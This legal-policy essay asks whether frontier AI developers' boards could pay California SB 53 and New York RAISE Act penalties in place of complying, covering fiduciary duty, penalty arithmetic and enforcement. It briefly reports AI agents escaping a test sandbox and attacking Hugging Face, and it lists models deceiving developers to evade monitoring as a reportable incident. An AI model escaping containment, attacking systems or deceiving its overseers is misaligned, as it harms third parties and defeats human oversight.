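# Paying Penalties Instead of Complying with Frontier AI Safety Laws

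## What the two laws require and what directors owe their company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Both laws require large developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to publish a document describing how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and to follow it. A large developer that doesn't faces a civil penalty, which is money a court orders a company to pay the state without a criminal conviction. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California and, after a first violation, up to $3 million in New York. Some of these companies take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so a board of directors could well calculate that breaking the law costs less than obeying it. Corporate law, which sets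 out what directors owe their company, determines whether they may act on that calculation.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York enacted a first version of the RAISE Act in 2025. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced it with a version closer to California's law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

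Both states leave the company to design its own safety practices, so the company writes much of the rule that it can later break. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces this approach to an evidence problem. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but late ones leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on developers, who hold most of the technical knowledge, to choose their methods and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies the means to check their claims.

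### The duties

The two statutes share their main definitions. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

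Both laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

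The central duty concerns the frontier AI framework, the document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. In the text of SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" it. The framework has to cover ten topics. Among them are:

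- the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and what the company does when a model reaches them
- how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. The ten topics match, but the wording differs slightly. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

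A frontier developer must issue a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say to what extent outside evaluators took part, and describe what else they did to follow their frameworks.

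Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models to the state. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

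Developers must report critical safety incidents as well. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from the point where the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

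- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out much that an ordinary reader would call an incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 does not require companies to report events below that threshold, so a board that keeps quiet about one is not choosing a penalty over compliance.

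The last main duty is honesty. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Both laws excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to run an anonymous internal channel through which employees who work on critical safety risks can report a serious danger or a violation of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom that report accuses. The RAISE Act does not require such a channel.

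### The penalty triggers

A large frontier developer becomes liable to a civil penalty in either state if it does any of the following:

1. It fails to publish or send in a document that the law requires, or the document does not meet the law's requirements.
2. It makes one of the false or misleading statements that the law forbids.
3. It fails to report a critical safety incident as the law requires.
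4. It fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to the cap. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clauses do not apply to them.

For a board tempted to pay penalties instead of complying, the violation that matters most is failing to follow the company's own framework. Suppose the framework promises that the company won't release any new model until outside experts have tested its usefulness in making biological weapons. Neither statute requires this, but once the promise is in the framework, releasing a model without the test breaks the law. A vaguer framework would give the company less to violate and make it harder to prove that the directors knew they were violating it.

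Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. California's provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows recovery in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". New York's, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), lets the attorney general sue and adds that nothing in the act creates a private right of action, which would let individuals or other companies sue over a violation. The New York office can separately fine a developer that neglects a filing requirement. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act.

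Shareholders can still sue directors for harming the company, because both statutes expressly leave duties and remedies under other law in place. Such a suit enforces the directors' duties to the company, which come from corporate law and exist whether or not anyone can sue under SB 53.

The rules may change. On November 18, 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that the state take over setting baseline safety standards from the companies. Its announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposed mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and SB 53 remains the law. A draft federal bill would instead override state AI laws, though StateScoop described it in November as still a discussion draft. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

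### What directors owe

Shareholders own a corporation, but its board of directors is in charge. The board sets long-term strategy, hires and fires the top executives, and either manages the business or oversees the people who do. Directors' duties come from the law of the state where the company incorporated, wherever its offices are, and large American companies most often choose Delaware. The state's own guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, puts deference to directors at the center of the system. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they acted with due care and in good faith. A board that chose a penalty over an expensive safety test would want this protection, but the good-faith requirement would make it difficult to claim.

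Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care concerns how they make decisions. They should inform themselves of material facts and look critically at what management tells them, though Delaware courts generally step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit. A director can breach it by self-dealing, which is what most people associate with the duty, such as by selling the company a building at an inflated price. Under Delaware's guide, a director can also breach it without personal gain. A corporation's charter, its founding document, typically allows it to pursue lawful business by lawful means, so directors may not make the company "violate the law in order to make a profit". The guide is a non-binding explanation for the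 public, so this point needs support from court decisions, but the guide shows how the state understands the duty.

When directors harm a company, the claim for damages belongs to the company. The board normally decides whom the company sues, and directors seldom vote to sue themselves, so the law allows a shareholder to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company, and the shareholder gains only through the value of their shares. Before the case can go ahead, the shareholder generally has to ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Abrams (2025), writing for insurers of directors and officers shortly before SB 53 took effect, predicted that the law's mandatory disclosures would supply material for claims against directors. After an incident, a plaintiff could compare the company's published framework with what its board knew at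 the time. Abrams based this prediction on earlier litigation over cybersecurity disclosures.

Exculpation, a charter provision or statute that frees directors from paying damages for some breaches of duty, limits what such a suit can recover. Delaware lets a company exculpate its directors for breaches of the duty of care because, according to the state's guide, directors who feared paying for honest mistakes would take too few risks. It does not allow this for breaches of the duty of loyalty. The charter will therefore probably protect directors from damages if a court finds that they were careless about SB 53, but it will not protect them if the court finds that they were disloyal.

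The oversight duty, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, applies to directors who made no decision. Under this duty, a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting, according to Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* Directors can breach it by never making that effort or by consciously ignoring the system's warnings. Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning intentional wrongdoing or conscious disregard of a known duty, rather than mere carelessness. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that a breach cannot be exculpated because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that the oversight duty is part of the duty of loyalty.

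In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court expected boards to watch more closely where a risk is "mission-critical", the courts' label for a risk so central to the business that the board must oversee it directly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to two later cases that built on this. In the Boeing litigation, the court stressed the board's obligation to organize its oversight around central safety and compliance risks, and a case about McDonald's extended oversight duties to corporate officers. Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* finds no clear standard in the Delaware cases for what counts as mission-critical.

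### The argument and a rival claim

Suppose the company whose framework promises outside testing before every release has two months of testing left when a competitor is about to launch. The company's top lawyer tells the board that releasing the model now would breach the framework and therefore SB 53, that the penalty cannot exceed $1 million, and that the delay would cost far more. The directors vote to release the model and pay the penalty if the attorney general sues. This is deliberate non-compliance, in which an informed board decides that the company will break a legal requirement and accept the penalty.

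The argument that these directors have put themselves at risk has five premises:

1. The statute imposes a duty. It does not offer a choice between obeying and paying.
2. The board knows that its plan breaches that duty.
3. The board adopts the plan anyway.
4. Doing so is bad faith, even if the plan is profitable.
5. Exculpation does not cover bad faith or knowing violations of law.

If all five are true, the charter does not protect the directors, and they could have to compensate the company personally. A shareholder would still have to get the case into court and show that the decision harmed the company.

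The statute's wording supports the claim that it imposes a duty. A developer "shall" comply with its framework, and both laws call a failure to do so a violation. Someone who sees fines as prices will answer that the penalty is in practice a fee for not complying, since it is capped and violators risk neither losing a license nor going to prison.

Whether the board knew it was breaking the law is a question of fact, and probably the hardest part of a real case to prove. Frameworks contain a lot of loose language. Directors who honestly read "appropriate testing" to mean the three weeks of testing they had already done may have misread the framework, but they have not knowingly broken the law. The directors in the example lose that excuse because of their lawyer's blunt advice, which few boards would want in their minutes.

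A recorded vote makes it easy to prove that the board went ahead on purpose. Without one, a plaintiff has to infer this from conduct. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that a company that builds a self-improving AI system without adequate monitoring has made a rational economic decision to forgo an expensive function. On this view, the failure is deliberate, which makes a bad-faith claim easier to bring. That seems too broad as a general rule, since companies also underspend on safety out of ignorance or confusion. The argument fits much better where someone showed the board the cost of complying and the size of the penalty.

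The directors' most natural defense to a charge of bad faith is that the plan was meant to profit the company and none of them gained personally. Delaware's guide explicitly rejects that defense. Exculpation depends on the state, since Nevada and Texas have their own rules about when directors must pay and how much they must have known for a violation to count as knowing.

In the oversight cases, courts expect directors to give the closest attention to mission-critical risks. According to the Harvard post, these cases suggest that courts may treat compliance with laws governing a company's core business as mission-critical, and SB 53 regulates the core business of a frontier developer. This reading counts against the argument that small fines make compliance a minor matter for a board. On that argument, a $1 million penalty cannot threaten a company with billions in revenue, so directors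 may leave SB 53 to the compliance staff and spend their own time on risks that could ruin the business.

Even if the rival claim is right about how much attention a board must give the law, it does not answer the five-premise argument, which is about a board that has considered the law and decided to break it. Directors might be entitled to leave the quarterly filings to their staff and still have no right to vote for a violation once the staff bring the question to them.

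## How large the penalties are beside developers' revenues

California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, including for repeat violations. New York's RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A court could order far less for a minor violation, such as publishing a report a day late.

A company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer has $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that. The best-known developers are much bigger. Alphabet and Meta reported 2025 revenue of about $403 billion and $201 billion. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported annualized revenue (current sales projected over a full year) of more than $20 billion at OpenAI and $14 billion at Anthropic. Both have grown so fast since then that $50 billion is a better round figure for a leading AI company's annual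 revenue at the end of 2026.

| Company | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the legal threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 53 hours |
| Anthropic (early 2026) | $14 billion | 0.007% | 38 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| OpenAI (early 2026) | $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| Round figure for late 2026 | $50 billion | 0.002% | 11 minutes | 32 minutes |
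| Meta (2025) | $201 billion | 0.0005% | under 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Alphabet (2025) | $403 billion | 0.0002% | 78 seconds | 4 minutes |

xAI is harder to place. It merged with the social network X in 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Both statutes count the revenue of affiliates, so xAI's own sales matter less than those of the whole group. Elon Musk had forecast about $15.5 billion of revenue in 2025 for SpaceX alone, and at that rate the group earns $1 million in about half an hour.

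A board deciding whether to break the law would compare the penalty it expects with what it stands to gain from the particular violation, rather than with the company's revenue. A $1 million penalty could deter even Alphabet from a violation that would save it only $200,000. Revenue has other limits as a benchmark, since a company with $50 billion in revenue may be losing money, and most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising.

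### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard version of that comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offense against the punishment, allowing for the chance that they escape it. For a company facing civil penalties, the sum is:

expected penalty = chance of enforcement × number of violations × amount per violation

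The chance of enforcement is the chance that the attorney general finds out about the violation, decides to sue and wins. A company that cares only about its average financial result will break the law whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty. A smaller expected penalty is enough to deter a company that dislikes risk.

On this theory, a state that rarely catches offenders can make up for it by imposing heavier penalties on those it catches. If it catches one violation in four, a fine of four times the harm makes offenders pay for the full harm on average. A low cap on penalties prevents this. Even if California caught every violation, the expected penalty for each one would be no more than $1 million.

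Suppose a developer's frontier AI framework requires another week of assessment before it can release a model that it expects to bring in $2 billion a year. Waiting forgoes about $38 million in revenue ($2 billion divided by 52). If the developer releases the model now, commits one violation and has a one in four chance of paying the $1 million maximum, its expected penalty is $250,000, or about 1/150 of the revenue lost by waiting. Even if the developer were certain to pay the full $1 million, the model would bring in that much in less than four and a half hours.

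The $38 million in forgone revenue is only a rough estimate of the cost of a week's delay. Some customers would buy a week later, and the company would save the expense of running the model in the meantime, but a competitor that launches first may take customers for much longer than a week. A single $1 million penalty, even if certain, would exceed the cost of the delay only if that cost were less than 3% of the forgone revenue.

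Even a small chance of a penalty, however, makes it worth complying with a cheap duty, such as sending the state a summary of an assessment that the company has already done. The low caps therefore matter most where a framework requires something expensive, such as holding back a finished model. The formula counts only penalties, not court orders or the other costs of breaking the law.

### What counts as one violation

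The number of violations could matter more than the cap. Neither statute defines what counts as one violation for these penalties, so a court would have to decide whether to count each document, each model or each day separately. The table applies several ways of counting to the early release above, assuming the company is certain to pay the maximum for each violation.

| How a court counts | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
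|---|---|---|---|
| The release as a whole | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| The breach of the framework, plus a transparency report that misstates the testing | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each of three versions of the model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day until the assessment is finished a week later | 7 | $7 million | $19 million |
| Each day for a year, if the company never finishes it | 365 | $365 million | $1.09 billion |

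The New York column applies the $3 million cap to every violation after the first, even in the same lawsuit. A court might instead apply that cap only when a company breaks the law again after being penalized.

For a one-week delay, the penalty is less than the $38 million gain under all of these counting methods. If the breach continued and violations were counted daily, the maximum penalty would pass $38 million on the 39th day in California and on the 14th in New York. A board would need to know which method a court would use before it could treat the penalty as a known cost, and no court has ruled on this.

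A company that wants a low count of violations can find some support in the statutes. New York has a separate penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement, a filing that identifies the developer and its owners. Morrison Foerster put it at $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. A company could argue that legislators who wrote a daily penalty there chose not to write one for breaches of a framework. The law firm Steptoe's examples of likely violations under SB 53 also suggest counting by failure: not publishing or updating a framework, not making a required disclosure, and not submitting an incident report.

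An attorney general could reply that on this reading a company that has broken its framework for one day has no further reason to stop. California courts have also accepted very high numbers of violations under other laws. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting individual marketing communications as separate violations at $1,250 each. Judges may be less willing to count that way when each violation can carry a $1 million penalty, since the total would soon be out of proportion to the offense.

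### The enforcement record

No lawsuit seeking penalties under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. New York's attorney general could not yet sue under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described it as the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide how to release models. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest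 model releases*).

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the AI agents that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, but it sued under laws other than its frontier AI safety law. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, an injunction, and the surrender of profits, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

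One of Bonta's allegations, that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for, closely resembles a violation of SB 53. General consumer law may have appealed to the state because it covers more, such as misleading statements to customers about ordinary cybersecurity, even when they are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

It would take 400 violations at $2,500 each to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but here too the total depends on the count. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would come to $200,000 per defendant. Bonta also alleges that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack on Hugging Face. If a court counted each of those as a violation, the total would be $44 million per defendant. Florida has also used general law against OpenAI, suing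 the company and Altman personally over ChatGPT in June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state was seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its consumer protection statute and other laws. A board that treats $1 million as the most its company could owe a state is therefore overlooking liability under general law.

We can infer little about the long-run chance of enforcement from one year without a case, especially under a new law. But violations seem hard to find. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI gave them access voluntarily, and they agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked.

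Even a formal investigation may uncover little. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). A court may reject these allegations, but if they are true, a company can make enforcement less likely by responding to subpoenas this way, and so further reduce the expected penalty.

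Enforcement may become more likely. California Attorney General Bonta's office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law when it announced a subpoena to OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). New York will have a dedicated enforcement unit from the start.

### How lawmakers arrived at the amounts

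California's first attempt, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of training a model. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have ordered a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have sued over a breach of any provision, whereas SB 53 limits penalties to listed failures, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*.

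Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was to its scope, not its fines. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, tried again with SB 53. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed an earlier version, the bill allowed the attorney general to seek a civil penalty but did not specify the amount. A later version set the maximum at $10 million, which legislators then cut to $1 million. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, explains that they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

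The same round of amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. In Becker's terms, the legislature reduced the penalty and gave up tools that would have raised the chance of enforcement. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it.

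New York went through much the same process a few months later. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law lowers the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that New York also dropped a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have outlawed some dangerous releases regardless of what the company had promised in its own documents.

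Hochul's main reason was to bring New York into line with California. This mattered to supporters of state AI laws because opponents complain of a "patchwork" of state rules and want Congress to override them. The policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025) had predicted that closer alignment between the two states would help answer the complaint. Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues explain in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*.

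In California the reasons were also partly political. Wiener told KQED that the aim was a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he [the governor] would sign". Newsom presented SB 53 as a way to add safeguards while keeping the state ahead on innovation. The committee's analysis describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and modest penalties fit that description. Some lawyers considered the penalties large, however, and Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) called $1 million per violation "a high ceiling" that was likely to encourage companies to comply. That is plausible for the paperwork duties, which are cheap to meet, but much less plausible for a safety test that delays a major release.

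A better argument for low caps is that companies write their own frameworks, so very large penalties would give their lawyers a strong reason to remove every specific promise, leaving the public with a vaguer document. This problem would be smaller if the state set the minimum content of the promises, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly leave that to the companies.

Critics think that legislators gave up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. According to Levi and colleagues, some safety advocates thought that New York's amendments had also weakened its legislation considerably. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced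 state policy by about two years. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

Much of this criticism concerns audits and incident reports rather than the size of fines. A higher cap would not have changed whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, since the state had concluded that the company had no duty to report it. The case for higher caps is strongest where the duty is clear and complying is expensive, as in the example of the delayed model.

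### Other ways to set a penalty

Illinois has focused on making enforcement more likely. Its frontier AI law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checks a company's conduct against its framework could find a missing safety test that an attorney general would otherwise never hear about. In the example above, though, audits alone would not be enough under a cap like California's, because the company would pay only $1 million for a single violation even if it were certain to be caught.

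Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation in California. A 3% chance of a fine that large would outweigh the $38 million gain from releasing a model a week early. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a one-week delay. But even a tenth of the maximum would be $150 million, and a company that saw a one in three chance of paying that would do better to wait and finish the assessment.

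## Other costs of non-compliance and the lawful alternatives

A board that weighs only the expected penalty overlooks other consequences. A company that hides one violation will probably have to commit others, and it risks investor lawsuits and perhaps a court order to comply. It can lawfully avoid most of these consequences because both states let a developer rewrite its own framework.

### How one breach leads to others

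In the earlier example, the board voted to release a model two months before outside experts finished the tests that the company's framework promises. The company must publish a transparency report with the model, and that report must cover the experts' part in assessing it.

If the company admits in the report that the testing is incomplete, it gives the attorney general evidence of a breach. If it leaves the testing out, the report probably falls short of what the law requires, which is a second violation. If it writes that the experts have finished, it makes a false statement about its compliance, and a company whose board voted to skip the test could hardly claim the exception for good-faith statements.

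The ban on misleading statements covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings, so the company would have to avoid misleading answers for as long as anyone asked about the model. Anthropic has itself argued that lying about compliance with a framework should be an explicit violation of law.

The framework is a harder case because breaking a promise later doesn't make it a false statement. But if the board had already decided not to keep the promise when the company published it, the framework misrepresented the company's plans. Courts have long treated a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a kind of fraud. A company that changes its mind later but leaves the old framework on its website falls between these two cases, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that leaving the page up counts as making a statement.

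Redaction would do little to help a developer hide an embarrassing breach. Developers may redact the documents they publish only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Investigators could later ask for it.

### Claims by investors

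Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to the value of their shares. Under the main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The rule also covers private companies, but large class actions are much easier when shares trade publicly, because courts can presume that investors relied on a market price that reflected the company's statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about shares sold in a registered public offering. Buyers don't have to prove that the company knew its offering documents were wrong, and directors can be personally liable unless they show that they investigated properly.

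The $1 million cap does not apply to these claims. If a hidden breach came to light and the shares of a company worth $500 billion fell by 1%, shareholders would lose $5 billion on paper. Only those who bought after the misleading statement and before the correction could claim, and such cases usually settle for a small fraction of the losses. But a settlement of even 1% of the $5 billion would be $50 million, more than the $38 million in revenue at stake in the earlier example of a week's delay.

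The cybersecurity case Abrams has in mind is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2023 lawsuit against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. A federal judge threw out most of the case the next year, including claims about vague boasts in blog posts and press releases. The judge let fraud claims proceed over a "security statement" on the company's website, which described password and access controls that, according to the SEC, employees knew to be poor. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. A frontier AI framework is similar to the security statement, since it is also on a company's website and describes particular practices that internal records could contradict.

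Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its offering documents show how much a developer may tell investors about safety. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", which is probably too general to sue over. The risk factors, where a company lists what could hurt its business, are more specific. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. One listed risk is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, leading to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm.

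Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that any safety-related controversy or incident "could prove significantly damaging to our business", whether or not Anthropic is at fault. Anthropic also told them that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny. After these statements, Anthropic would struggle to argue that a safety violation could cost it no more than the fine.

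Anthropic has also told investors where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for handling increasingly dangerous models. On November 2 it added a warning that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it said it had met the threshold. When a company makes its safety policy part of its case to investors, a false claim about following it may mislead them as well as the public.

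Warning investors about a risk doesn't protect a company that knows the risk has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court for California and other western states revived a suit against Alphabet, whose filings had warned of possible privacy failures after Google had found a serious one. A developer would face the same objection if it warned that it "may" fail to follow its safety policies after its board had voted not to follow them.

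A developer may also lose customers. Abrams suggests that businesses review a developer's SB 53 disclosures before building its tools into their own work, and a business that relied on a false disclosure might cancel its contract. Steptoe lists the loss of public goodwill as a further consequence.

### Employees who report a breach

The employees who run safety tests are the most likely to notice when one is skipped. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and the company may not punish them for it or use a contract to silence them. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees.

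A covered employee can also report through the company's anonymous internal channel, and the company must update that employee every month on its investigation. If managers skipped the test without telling the board, the directors might learn of it from the employee reports they receive each quarter. They would then have to choose between fixing the breach and knowingly letting it continue. The reports could later serve as evidence of what the directors knew.

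An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, although no private person can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. In AGORA's copy of the act, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

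These protections raise the chance of enforcement in the formula for the expected penalty. It is hard to say by how much, since an employee with valuable shares in the company has a financial reason to keep quiet. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should give some idea of how often employees use the protections.

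### Whether a court could order compliance

The penalty sections of both final statutes provide only for monetary penalties, so under those sections alone a developer could pay and carry on as before. But each law also has a savings clause, which says that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The states may therefore be able to use older statutes to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

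California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Stimmel Law's *Unlawful Business Acts California Definitions and Remedies* explains that the ban on unlawful practices "borrows" violations from other laws, so a company that breaks another statute can be liable under this one too. Section 17203, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Under that wording, an attorney general who learned of the board's plan in time could try to stop the release.

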